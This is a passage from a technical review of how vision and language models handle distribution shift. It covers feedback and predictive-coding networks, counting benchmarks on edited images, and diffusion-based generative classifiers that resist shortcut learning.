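R̂_train is the average loss on n training examples, B is the largest possible loss, Δ is the distance between the two distributions (from 0 to 1), and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. Like the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, this is only an upper limit. It also can't hold as stated for a model fitted to the same n examples. A program that memorised them would have zero training loss, so with no shift the bound would guarantee good results on new examples, even though the program could only guess at them.

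The experiments are more convincing than the bound, but they provide little evidence about large models. Training only on two operations on strings of letters gives a network little incentive to learn each operation as a reusable rule. Large models train on many kinds of problems, many of which reward learning reusable rules. Even the models in the experiments quickly learned the new combination once it made up about 0.015% of the training data. This fits the evidence from CLIP, where a modest share of drawings made a large difference. The scoring was also strict, since a single wrong letter counted as failure.

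The researchers found similar trends when they fine-tuned two larger models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, on the same task. This supports their argument, but fine-tuning on a narrow task can itself make a model less flexible, as further training on ImageNet does to CLIP. The researchers acknowledge that the artificial task lacks much of the richness of natural language and that they couldn't measure how far a real question is from a commercial model's training data.

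### What the proofs settle

The strongest evidence against the strong version of the critique now comes from mathematics. In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. The proof is written in a language called Lean. A day after its release, the communities that develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof as correct after running several independent checking programs, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

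Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced another such result in September, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and had formulated it fully in Lean.

If a neural network proved the Riemann hypothesis, it would produce something that no training set contained. A defender of the strong version of the critique could say that the network was still filling gaps between examples, because it found the right combination of known kinds of steps. But human mathematicians also build new proofs this way, so filling gaps in this sense is not much of a limitation.

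Alpöge worked with Claude throughout, so we can't conclude from the proof that Claude could have produced it alone. But he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he was releasing the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

However, a system can do this and still be unreliable at recognising things in unfamiliar images. When a computer can check each step, wrong attempts only waste time. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and the attempts are independent. After 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, and the checker will identify any attempt that succeeded. An image classifier that read chest X-rays correctly once in 1,000 tries would be useless, because a hospital could not tell from the X-ray which answer was right.

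The rules are also more stable in mathematics than in vision. A valid step in Lean is valid in every proof, whereas a metal marker that correlates with pneumonia in one collection of X-rays may not in another. Researchers therefore need to test vision models under distribution shift separately.

### Rabbits with four ears

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five of the newer models, which take both images and text, on altered pictures of familiar animals. The researchers added a leg to each bird or mammal and asked the models to count the legs. On average, the models were right 2.12% of the time.

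*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 554 pairs of images. One image in each pair was normal, and the other was edited to show an unusual number of some part, such as four ears on a rabbit. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the edited ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these figures come from the majority vote of 25 people on each image, so a typical individual probably did somewhat worse.

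In about 77% of their mistakes on edited images, the models gave the usual number for that object, which suggests that the problem was mostly not an inability to count. The kind of animal predicts the number of ears almost perfectly in ordinary photographs, so a model can answer without looking at the ears, much as it can classify cows by the grass. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal images, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% on the edited ones, compared with 64.6% for the open model Gemma-4-31B.

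More photographs of ordinary rabbits might not help, since they would only strengthen the link between rabbits and two ears. Larger models did better on the edited images in most model families. Warning the models that some images had been altered raised their average score by 4.3 points, and letting four open models reason before answering raised their average by 3.8 points. People didn't need the warning, even though they have hardly any more experience of four-eared rabbits than the models do.

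But these tests leave out the strongest systems at their best. Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning off in their main comparison, and neither of the two commercial models they tested was its maker's most capable. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop on edited images, from 78.3% to 46.7% for GPT-5 and from 70.7% to 46.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. Those models are even older than the ones Alzahrani and colleagues tested, and the researchers deliberately reminded them of the usual answer before asking the question. Cropping or enlarging the relevant part of the image helped both models.

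A more recent test, *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), uses unedited images and includes only questions that three people independently answered correctly. The best of eight models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of all the questions and 27.5% of the counting questions, even though a question counted as solved if any one of three attempts was right. The benchmark excludes questions that models already answered reliably, so these scores don't measure how often GPT-6 Astra misreads ordinary pictures. They do show that a model with very broad training can still fail at visual tasks that people find easy.

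## Recognition that uses feedback to settle on an answer

Broader training data gives a network better weights before it receives an image. Another approach adds feedback, like that in the human visual system, while the network processes the image. *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (Huang, Gornet and colleagues, 2020) cites studies suggesting that people need this feedback to recognise difficult images.

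Several groups have built networks that use feedback in a similar way. Such a network makes a first guess, works out what input that guess implies, and compares that input with the actual one. It then revises the guess and repeats until the implied and actual inputs roughly agree.

### Revising estimates until they fit

Achler and Amir criticised the reliance on training and test data that match, and proposed regulatory feedback as an alternative that would cope with new combinations of familiar patterns. *A Flexible Online Classifier using Supervised Generative Reconstruction During Recognition* (Achler, 2011) gives a full account of the method.

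The network stores a list of expected features for each class. In his example, the features are wheels, horizontal lines, handlebars and seats, so the list for a bicycle is (2, 1, 1, 1) and the list for a unicycle is (1, 0, 0, 1). The lists make up a matrix M, in which Mₖᵢ is the expected amount of feature k in class i. The input X lists the features actually present, and the output Y contains an estimate of how much of each class is present. The network then computes a reconstruction, MY, the features that would be present if those estimates were right.

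In each round, the network updates every estimate by the rule

Yᵢ ← Yᵢ × (1/Vᵢ) Σₖ Mₖᵢ · Xₖ/(MY)ₖ,

where Vᵢ is the sum of the numbers in the list for class i. For each feature, the network divides the actual amount by the reconstructed amount. A ratio above 1 means that the current estimates account for too little of that feature, and a ratio below 1 means that they account for too much. The network averages the ratios over the features of each class, with more weight on features that the class has more of, and multiplies the estimate for the class by this average.

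Suppose the input is a unicycle, (1, 0, 0, 1), and both estimates start at 0.5. The reconstruction is then (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1), so the ratios are 0.67, 0, 0 and 1. The weighted averages are (2 × 0.67 + 1)/5 = 0.47 for the bicycle and (0.67 + 1)/2 = 0.83 for the unicycle. The new estimates are about 0.23 for the bicycle and 0.42 for the unicycle. After another round they are 0.18 and 0.56, and after ten rounds they are 0.005 and 0.99, close to the correct answer of 0 and 1.

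Both estimates fall at first because together they account for too many wheels. As the bicycle's estimate shrinks, more of the wheel and the seat is left for the unicycle to explain, so the unicycle's estimate rises again. The bicycle's estimate keeps falling because the input has no horizontal lines or handlebars. Towards the end, each round multiplies the bicycle's estimate by about three fifths.

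A second version of the network changes the estimates gradually to reduce the squared difference between the input and the reconstruction:

dY/dt = Mᵀ(X − MY).

(The paper prints the bracket with the opposite sign, which would push the estimates away from the answer.) If only one set of estimates reproduces the input exactly, and none of them is negative, both versions settle on it. The multiplicative rule never makes an estimate negative. It has the same form as Richardson–Lucy deconvolution, which astronomers have used since the 1970s to sharpen blurred images.

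### Adding a class without changing the others

A feedforward classifier can't use the lists of expected features as its weights. Multiplying the unicycle's features by each list and adding up the products would give the bicycle a score of 3 and the unicycle only 2. Weights that work are (0.2, 0.4, 0.4, −0.2) for the bicycle and (0.2, −0.6, −0.6, 0.8) for the unicycle. They come from the pseudoinverse of M, which turns a set of features back into the estimates that would produce it.

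These weights are much harder to interpret than the stored list, which shows directly that a bicycle has two wheels and a unicycle has one. The feedforward weight for wheels is 0.2 in both cases, and the weight of −0.6 for handlebars reflects that a unicycle has none. *Shedding weights* (Achler, Omar and Amir, 2008) describes a network that stores only positive facts, such as that a bicycle has handlebars, and uses feedback during recognition to infer the negative ones.

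Suppose someone adds a rollerblade, with the list (4, 0, 0, 0). The lists for the bicycle and the unicycle stay the same, but all eight of their feedforward weights change, to (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) for the bicycle and (0, −0.5, −0.5, 1) for the unicycle. All eight also change if someone instead updates the bicycle's list to reflect that half of all bicycles lack a horizontal bar, which alters only one number in the stored lists.

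This matters because ordinary networks tend to lose what they learned about old classes when they train only on new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Achler worries that learning one new fact could require changing thousands or millions of weights in a large feedforward network, though he accepts that some networks might need fewer changes.

But the example doesn't show that feedback is necessary. A program that keeps the lists can compute the new feedforward weights from them in one step, without going back to the old training images. A classifier that stores the average of each class and picks the nearest average can also add a class without using feedback or changing the other classes.

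Achler's network learns by averaging the features of the training examples in each class. On random data that a straight boundary could separate, it was as accurate as a one-layer perceptron. It learned hundreds of times faster but took tens of times longer to classify each example. Achler suggests that the brain might start with feedback and use it to train a faster feedforward system as a task becomes routine.

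Averaging works less well when a class has several very different appearances. A bicycle looks like a thin vertical strip with handlebars from the front and like two large circles from the side, and the average of these views matches neither. The example also starts with a list of wheels and handlebars, but finding them in a grid of pixels is most of the difficulty in recognising a photograph. Achler acknowledges that his method does not solve the problems caused by changes in lighting, shading, size and rotation.

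He still defends the general idea. By 2023 he was arguing that the brain can learn a new piece of information in one go, without the rehearsal that trial-and-error training requires, and that it regulates its own inputs during recognition. He also thought that neuroscientists had borrowed too many of their theories from computer science.

### Several patterns in one input

The more important claim for distribution shift is that feedback lets a network recognise mixtures of patterns after training only on single patterns. In the test on 26 patterns, *Evaluating the role of feedback regulation in recognition processing* counts a mixture of k patterns as recognised if the k most active outputs are correct. According to the paper, only the feedback network could recognise mixtures without training on them.

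But the mixtures in the test were sums of the patterns' features, and a feedforward network can also get the right answer for such sums. A bicycle and a unicycle together give (3, 1, 1, 2). With the feedforward weights above, the bicycle's score is 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 1 and the unicycle's is 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 1.6 = 1, so a single pass finds both.

This holds for every mixture of this kind. If W is the pseudoinverse and the input is X = MY, then WX = WMY = Y, provided that no pattern is a weighted sum of the others. Ordinary training on the single patterns finds these weights if it minimises the squared error and starts with all weights at zero. A simple linear network could therefore handle all 2.5 million mixtures after training on 26 patterns. If the rivals in the test failed, the cause was their particular design or training, since a feedforward network can do the task.

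Regulatory feedback has a clearer advantage when the input doesn't match any mixture exactly. Suppose a bush hides the seat of a unicycle, so the input is (1, 0, 0, 0). The feedforward weights give the bicycle and the unicycle 0.2 each, and the least-squares version of the feedback network settles on the same values. The multiplicative rule settles on 0 for the bicycle and 0.5 for the unicycle. It favours the unicycle because a bicycle would imply more features that are missing from the input.

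That conclusion isn't always right, since one wheel of a bicycle sticking out from behind a wall would produce the same input. If a bicycle's horizontal bar and handlebars are hidden but its wheels and seat are visible, the input is (2, 0, 0, 1), and the network settles on 1.5 unicycles and no bicycle. The rule can't represent that a feature may be present but hidden.

Real objects also don't add together the way the patterns in the test do. When an F and an L appear together, both the feedback network and the pseudoinverse can tell them from an E if the input includes the number of uprights. If the detectors register only whether a stroke is present, the feedback network settles on E, because feedback can't recover information missing from the input.

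The rule also doesn't protect a network from shortcuts. Suppose cows appear on grass and camels on sand in 95% of the images, and the features are cow shape, camel shape, grass and sand. Averaging gives (1, 0, 0.95, 0.05) for cows and (0, 1, 0.05, 0.95) for camels. For a cow on sand, the network settles on about 0.53 for the cow and 0.47 for the camel, because a camel accounts for the sand much better than a cow. If the background features count for twice as much, the estimates are 0.35 for the cow and 0.65 for the camel, so the network gets the animal wrong.

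Regulatory feedback can therefore help with one kind of shift, in which familiar features appear in new combinations. It helps little when the features themselves change, as they do with a new camera, or when a feature is no longer associated with a class.

### Why similar patterns take longer

A feedforward network takes the same time for every image, but a feedback network may need more rounds for some inputs than for others. Achler measured this with pairs of patterns from his set of 26, which he had based on letters and described with 512 features. He defined the similarity of two patterns as

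Σₖ min(aₖ, bₖ) / Σₖ max(aₖ, bₖ),

where aₖ and bₖ are the amounts of feature k in each pattern. It is 0 for patterns with nothing in common and 1 for identical ones. For the bicycle and the unicycle it is 2/5, or 0.4.

For each pair, he gave the network one of the patterns as input but started the estimate for the other pattern at 1 and the estimate for the correct one at 0.0001. He then counted the rounds until the estimate for the correct pattern reached 0.9. Similarity ranged from 0.08 to 0.76 across the pairs, and with both versions of the rule, the network needed more rounds when the patterns were more similar.

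People are also slower to find an object among others that resemble it, and Achler points out that he didn't have to add anything to the model to produce this effect. He estimates that one round would take neurons about 2 to 6 milliseconds, so recognition would take about 12 to 150 milliseconds in total, which is plausible for a brain.

The result is weak evidence that brains use this method, though, because many procedures that improve an answer step by step slow down when two candidates are almost equally good. A brain that made a single feedforward pass and then collected evidence until one answer was clearly ahead would also be slower with similar objects. Achler mentions several other models of the effect and argues that his is more general because it needs no special settings for competition or timing. His simulation also compared only two patterns at a time, whereas a person looking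 for an object usually has to search a scene.

### Predictive coding

To apply the same idea to photographs, a network needs feedback through many layers. Much of this work draws on predictive coding, a theory of the brain that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard applied to vision in 1999. In this theory, each level of the visual system predicts the activity of the level below it. The higher level then corrects itself using an error signal, which is the difference between its prediction and the actual activity.

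Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, added such a loop to two convolutional networks already trained on ImageNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. They left the original weights unchanged and gave each stage feedback weights, which they trained on clean photographs to reconstruct the activity of the stage below. This training needs no labels.

When the network receives an image, it first makes an ordinary forward pass. It then updates the activity eₙ of each stage n over a series of rounds:

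eₙ(t+1) = β·F(eₙ₋₁(t+1)) + λ·dₙ(t) + (1 − β − λ)·eₙ(t) − α·∇ε(t).

F(eₙ₋₁) is the usual forward signal from the stage below, and dₙ is the prediction from the stage above. The third term keeps some of the stage's previous activity. The last term adjusts the activity to reduce ε, the error in this stage's own prediction of the stage below. With the standard settings, β is 0.8, λ is 0.1 and α is 0.01. Before the error correction, then, about 80% of the new activity comes from the forward signal, 10% from the prediction from above and 10% from the previous round.

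The researchers added increasing amounts of random noise to the ImageNet test photographs and compared accuracy after the first pass with accuracy after 15 rounds.

| Noise level | VGG16, first pass | VGG16, 15 rounds | EfficientNetB0, first pass | EfficientNetB0, 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 71.5% | 77.3% | 75.4% |
| 0.5 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 57.7% | 56.2% |
| 0.75 | 16.7% | 18.5% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
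| 1.0 | 5.6% | 7.1% | 17.0% | 23.6% |

The gains from feedback are small compared with the damage from the noise. The highest noise level lowered EfficientNetB0's accuracy by 60 points, and feedback raised it by 6.6. But feedback lowered the network's accuracy by about two points on clean photographs, and slightly at the lowest noise level.

The feedback weights were trained without noise, yet the reconstructions moved closer to the clean photographs over successive rounds. The activity inside both networks also became more like their activity for the clean photographs. Feedback that carries information about how images normally look would ideally have these effects.

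On the ImageNet-C corruptions, the standard settings helped against several kinds of random noise but did not improve the average score. Choksi and colleagues then adjusted the settings using photographs with Gaussian noise, and the average improved for both networks. But Gaussian noise is one of the corruptions in the test, so this resembles the training methods that worked only when researchers had some data from the new domain. With ResNets, another family of networks, they could always improve accuracy by choosing settings separately for each kind of noise, but they struggled to find one set that worked for every kind. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of noise to expect could not rely on separate settings.

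Choksi and colleagues also re-examined an earlier predictive-coding network by Haiguang Wen and colleagues, which had seemed to raise accuracy on small photographs from about 60% to more than 70%. Minor changes in how the feedforward version was trained raised its accuracy to 70%. With a small design change as well, it averaged 72%, about the same as the network with feedback. The original comparison had used a weak baseline, as did many comparisons of training methods for distribution shift.

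### Making the image and the label agree

CNN-F, a network by Huang and colleagues, uses feedback to look for a self-consistent combination of image features h, label y and hidden variables z. The hidden variables record details that the label leaves out, such as which units were active and where the strongest responses were. The combination is self-consistent if each of the three is the most probable value given the other two.

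The network starts with an ordinary forward pass, which produces scores for the classes and values for the hidden variables. The feedback path then uses both to generate the features g that it would expect for such an image. Next, the network moves its current features part of the way towards these,

h ← h + η(g − h),

where η sets the size of the step, and makes another forward pass. During this pass, feedback also affects how the units respond. Where the feedback signal is negative, a unit passes on negative input with its sign reversed and blocks positive input, the opposite of what it would normally do. Training rewards the network in every round for the right label and for generating features close to the real ones. CNN-F is therefore partly a model of how images look, an idea that diffusion classifiers take much further.

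Huang and colleagues show that CNN-F's feedback can restore blurred and noisy pictures, but their main accuracy figures are for adversarial attacks, which change an image's pixels very slightly in whatever way most misleads the network. They trained CNN-F and an ordinary network on attacked images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Under the most damaging attack, the ordinary network's accuracy was 42.3% and CNN-F's was 48.9%. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing, the figures were 77.1% and 78.3%. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed.

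The gain depended on the kind of attack. Under an attack that finds harmful changes by trying many small alterations to the image, the ordinary network was right on 66.6% of the CIFAR-10 images. CNN-F was right on only 51.5% when the attack targeted its answer after the last round, though averaging the answers from all rounds raised this to 58.8%. Feedback may therefore make some attacks harder while making the network more vulnerable to others. Every additional round also requires a feedback pass and a forward pass, which slows both training and recognition.

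### Training the two directions together

*Brain-like Flexible Visual Inference by Harnessing Feedback-Feedforward Alignment* (Toosi and Issa, 2023) uses feedback in learning as well as in recognition. In ordinary training, error signals travel back through a copy of the forward weights. Many neuroscientists doubt that a brain could do this, because its backward connections would have to match the strengths of its forward ones.

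Their network has a forward path that turns an image into class scores and a feedback path that turns the scores back into an image. The forward path learns to classify the image and the feedback path learns to reconstruct it, with each path's error signals traveling through the other's weights. The two sets of weights become more alike during training. Afterwards, the network can run in a loop, using each reconstruction as the next input.

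On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the new network was slightly less accurate on clean images than one with ordinary training, but it kept more of its accuracy under noise, although neither had trained on noisy images. A third network, in which error signals travelled back through fixed random weights, was also unusually robust to noise. Its backward connections could not reconstruct images, so at least some of the robustness seems to come from how these networks learn and would not require feedback during recognition.

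When the researchers ran the loop on noisy digits, accuracy stayed about the same from round to round, and the main benefit was cleaner pictures. They also covered part of each digit with a black square and let the network fill in the gap, adding random noise in every round. The completed digits look convincing, but the researchers judged them mostly by eye, so there is no figure for how much the loop helps with occlusion.

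Handwritten digits are among the easiest images for machine learning systems to recognize. On CIFAR-10, the method was clearly less accurate than ordinary training, and Toosi and Issa list the difficulty of scaling it to ImageNet as a limitation.

### Feedback or something else

A network with feedback usually differs in other ways from the network it is compared with. It may have more weights, use several passes instead of one, or have connections within each layer that carry activity over from the previous time step. Any of these differences could explain better performance.

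Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2025), in *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models*, controlled for these differences. They trained small networks with three convolutional layers. All the networks processed an image for ten time steps and had connections within each layer, and half also had feedback from the top layer to the bottom one. Both groups had the same number of trainable weights, and the researchers trained several copies of each network so that a lucky random start wouldn't decide the result.

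All the networks reached about 70% accuracy on ordinary test images, with those without feedback slightly ahead. The networks without feedback also did better on images with added Gaussian noise. Feedback helped under noise only when training included dropout, which here randomly silenced half the units at a time. Networks with both feedback and dropout were then more accurate than all the others. Under adversarial attacks, feedback helped at high strengths even without dropout, but the combination was again the best.

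Greco and colleagues suggest that dropout keeps units from relying too heavily on one another, while feedback stabilises the network's activity. They see dropout's silencing of units as a rough imitation of the random variation in real neurons. Adding feedback connections alone did not make the networks robust to noise.

The researchers let each network stop once its confidence reached a threshold, which they chose to best balance speed and accuracy. The networks with both feedback and dropout then took about half as long as those with neither, but were about ten percentage points less accurate. So feedback need not make recognition slower, though an engineer might not accept that loss of accuracy.

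Calhas and Oliveira (2025) tested feedback on a larger scale in *Deep Feedback Models*. Their design sends a signal from the top of a network back to the bottom, combines it with the image, and makes another pass through the whole network. The network gives its answer after five passes. Each pass changes the internal state less than the one before, which keeps the loop stable.

On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, feedback raised accuracy from 36.3% to 41.8% without noise and from 26.0% to 27.8% with the most noise. The networks had trained with the same amount of noise as in the test, so these results don't measure how well they cope with a shift. Feedback also helped less as the noise increased, the opposite of what one would expect if it were especially useful for unclear images.

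Feedback helped more when there were fewer training examples. With 512 full-size photographs per class, the network with feedback scored 64.4% and the ordinary one 59.0%. With the whole training set, about 1,280 photographs per class, both scored above 72%. Part of the benefit may therefore disappear with enough data. Feedback would then be less useful for models that train on billions of images and more useful in medicine, where labelled images are often scarce.

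Calhas and Oliveira tested the effect of distribution shift by training networks on clean photographs of the retina and testing them on images with eight kinds of corruption, such as blur, lower contrast and reduced brightness. Feedback improved the AUC for seven kinds and lowered it slightly for Gaussian noise. The largest gain was for darkened images, from 0.623 to 0.663. The average AUC rose from 0.683 to 0.697.

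The researchers also ran the same network for five passes with the feedback signal set to zero. It averaged 0.688, so about a third of the gain came from repeated passes. Another network with loops only within its layers averaged 0.694, although it needed far more computing. Most of the advantage over an ordinary network may therefore not depend on top-down signals.

Feedback raised the AUC on clean retina photographs from 0.707 to 0.722, about as much as on the corrupted ones. The network with feedback therefore seems slightly better at the task in general, with little sign of added robustness. Other recent results also suggest small effects. In its assessment of *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences*, a study of networks that combine sight and sound, the journal eLife describes the benefits of feedback for learning and robustness as modest.

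## Classifying by modelling the whole input

Feedback networks generate an image, or image features, to correct a first guess. A generative classifier relies entirely on modelling the input. It learns what inputs of each class look like and picks the class that best explains the input it is given. Most image classifiers are instead discriminative, which means they learn the probability of a label given the input and don't have to model the input itself.

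### Bayes' rule and likely causes

A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of an image x given a label y. Bayes' rule turns this into the probability of the label given the image:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / Σ p(x | y′) p(y′),

where p(y) is how common the class is and the sum runs over all the classes. The bottom line is the same for every label, so the classifier picks the label with the largest p(x | y) p(y).

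*Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) traces the idea to Hermann von Helmholtz, who argued in 1867 that the brain may have to infer the likely causes of what the senses receive. In a generative classifier, the label corresponds to the cause. Achler's feedback network belongs to the same tradition. The idea was hard to test on ordinary photographs until recently, because nobody had a good enough model of how photographs look.

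### Predicting the noise under each label

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, changed that. In training, a program adds random noise to an image, and the network learns to predict the noise from the noisy image and its label. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time.

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, turned such networks into classifiers without any further training:

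1. Draw a noise level t and random noise ε, and mix the noise into the image: xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε. The number ᾱₜ is close to 1 for a little noise and close to 0 for a lot.
2. For each candidate label y, have the network predict the noise, and record the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, y)‖².
3. Repeat with many draws and average the errors for each label.
4. Choose the label with the lowest average.

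Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean image, and the right label makes that prediction easier. The negative of the average error approximates log p(x | y), up to a constant that is the same for every label.

Using the same draws for every label is important because the error varies a great deal from draw to draw, while the difference between two labels is much steadier. For example, the right and wrong labels might have errors of 0.31 and 0.33 on one draw, and 0.52 and 0.54 on another. The right label has the lower error both times. If each label had its own draw, the comparison might be 0.52 for the right label against 0.33 for the wrong one, and the wrong label would be chosen.

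For text, each training example begins with a marker for its class, and the network learns to predict each word from the marker and the words before it. To classify a comment, a user runs the network once with each marker and picks the class that makes the whole comment most probable.

### Why this should weaken shortcuts

A discriminative classifier can stop learning about cows and camels once it can predict most of the labels from the background. A generative classifier has to keep learning about the animals because its loss depends on how well it models the whole image, including details such as the camel's hump.

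A classifier that models both shape and background can give them different weights. Suppose that 95% of camel pictures and 5% of cow pictures show sand, and that a cow-like shape appears in 99.9% of cow pictures and 0.1% of camel pictures. For a cow on sand, the shape favours "cow" by 999 to 1 and the sand favours "camel" by 19 to 1. If cows and camels are equally common and the cues are independent within each class, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 53 to 1 for "cow", a probability of about 98%.

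But Bayes' rule does not itself remove shortcuts. A perfect model of p(x | y) would make the same predictions as a perfect discriminative classifier, and would still use the hospital as a clue to pneumonia. Any advantage of the generative approach has to come from differences in what the two kinds of classifier learn from limited data.

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li and colleagues looked for this difference on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a classifier labels as toxic or not. In discriminative training, the signal from comments that fitted the shortcut soon vanished, and the signal from the exceptions faded later. In generative training, both signals stayed about equally strong. This fits the explanation, but a steady signal doesn't prove that a generative model is learning the right cue, because the model can always raise the probability of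 a given comment a little more.

They also tested whether the benefit comes simply from the better features a network might learn by modelling text. They moved the class marker to the end, so that the network learned to model comments in general and then to predict the label. Its accuracy on the worst group was 35.4%, compared with 61.4% with the marker at the beginning and 35.7% when trained on labels alone. The benefit therefore seems to come from modelling the comment given the class.

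### Results on five datasets

The main experiment compared generative classifiers with discriminative classifiers trained either in the ordinary way or with one of several methods designed to counter shortcuts. All the classifiers were trained from scratch, without information about the shortcuts. For images, the discriminative classifiers were ResNets of three sizes, trained with a range of settings, and the generative classifiers were diffusion models that used the default settings for image generation.

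| Dataset | Familiar data, ordinary | Familiar data, generative | Shifted data, ordinary | Shifted data, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (celebrity photographs) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite photographs) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

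For the tissue slides, the shifted data came from a new hospital. For the other datasets, the last two columns give accuracy on the worst group.

The generative classifiers beat every other classifier on the shifted data, but not always by much. On the celebrity photographs, a discriminative classifier trained on equal numbers of photographs from each class reached 68.9% on the worst group and 94.1% overall, so there is little reason to prefer the generative classifier there. On CivilComments, the generative classifier gained 8 points on the worst group but lost almost 11 points overall, which a website with millions of comments might not accept.

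On Waterbirds and the satellite photographs, the generative classifiers did better on both kinds of data but fell on the same line as the others, so they showed no effective robustness. They showed effective robustness on the celebrity photographs and CivilComments, and possibly on the tissue slides, where the results were noisy.

Size is unlikely to explain the gains. The diffusion model had 395 million weights and the smallest ResNet only 26 million, but larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds or the tissue slides. A stronger objection is that the diffusion models worked on images compressed by a network that had already trained on other data. When Li and colleagues replaced that network with a simple method fitted only to the training images, accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. This is still far above 32.2%, but more than a third of the gain on Waterbirds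 depended on the pretrained network. On the tissue slides, the simple method did better than the network, with 93.8% accuracy at the new hospital.

### When each kind of classifier wins

Li and colleagues then studied a problem simple enough to analyse. The label y is +1 or −1, and each example has three kinds of features:

- a core cue, drawn from a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation σ;
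- a shortcut, which equals yB in 90% of examples and −yB in the rest;
- about a thousand noise values, which have nothing to do with the label.

The discriminative method was logistic regression. The generative method was linear discriminant analysis, which models each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points. The two clouds have different centres, μ₊ and μ₋, but the same spread, Σ, and the weights of the classifier are

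w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

The features here are independent within each class, so the weight of each one is the difference between its two class averages divided by its variance within a class. With σ = 0.15, the core cue has a variance of 0.0225, so with enough data its weight approaches 2/0.0225, or about 89. The shortcut averages 0.8B in one class and −0.8B in the other, with a variance of 0.36B², so its weight approaches 1.6B/0.36B², or about 4.4/B. Because the shortcut has size B, it contributes about 4.4 to the score, however large B is.

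Logistic regression has no such protection and favours shortcuts with large values, as in the experiment by Puli and colleagues. In the simulations, linear discriminant analysis put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression relied on the shortcut until it had thousands of examples.

The result reverses when the core cue is less reliable. With σ = 0.6, the weight of the core cue approaches only 5.6, so the shortcut counts for nearly as much. Even with unlimited data, linear discriminant analysis would correctly classify 99.9% of examples where the shortcut holds and 63% of those where it misleads. In the simulation, it did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data.

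Using 32 training examples, Li and colleagues also varied the strength of the shortcut and the amount of noise. With a lot of noise, the discriminative method overfitted, and the generative method did better on both familiar and shifted data. With little noise, the discriminative method did better on both. With a moderate amount of noise and a strong shortcut, the discriminative method did better on familiar data and the generative method did better on shifted data.

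A generative classifier therefore relies most on whichever cue varies least within a class. This helps when the real cue varies less than the shortcut, as a bird's shape may vary less than its background. It would help less with a disease that looks different in every patient. This variation is hard to measure in a collection of photographs, so the analysis is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them.

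### Image generators that make human-like errors

Jaini and colleagues asked whether generative classifiers also behave more like people. They used three large image generators: the diffusion models Imagen and Stable Diffusion, and Parti, which builds an image piece by piece. They tested these models on the 17 sets of altered images from Geirhos and colleagues' comparison with people, and wrote each label as a caption, such as "A bad photo of a dog".

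Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, Stable Diffusion 93% and Parti 92%, all close to the 96% for people. Imagen classified 71% of the altered images correctly, about the same as people. All three generators did much worse than people on rotated images and also had trouble producing upside-down pictures on request.

To compare the errors themselves, the researchers used error consistency, which measures how far two observers err on the same images beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. It is

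κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of images by chance. If they agree on 78%, κ is 0.10/0.32, or about 0.31. Imagen's error consistency with people was also 0.31, the highest of any model at the time. CLIP reached 0.28, Stable Diffusion 0.26 and Parti 0.23.

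These results don't show that generative classification is responsible, because the three generators also differed from the other models in training data, size and language network. Jaini and colleagues suspected that the cause was the noise used in diffusion training, which hides fine texture more than overall shape. When they trained and tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on images with similar noise, its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%. But its accuracy on the altered images fell from 56% to 43%, and its errors became slightly less like people's.

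Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) give a simpler explanation of Imagen's results in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. Imagen shrinks every image to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they blurred the test images for a version of CLIP, without retraining it, its shape bias rose from 60% to 96% and its error consistency rose from 0.28 to 0.37, well above Imagen's. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. People saw each image only briefly, and human vision is not very sensitive to fine detail in so short a time.

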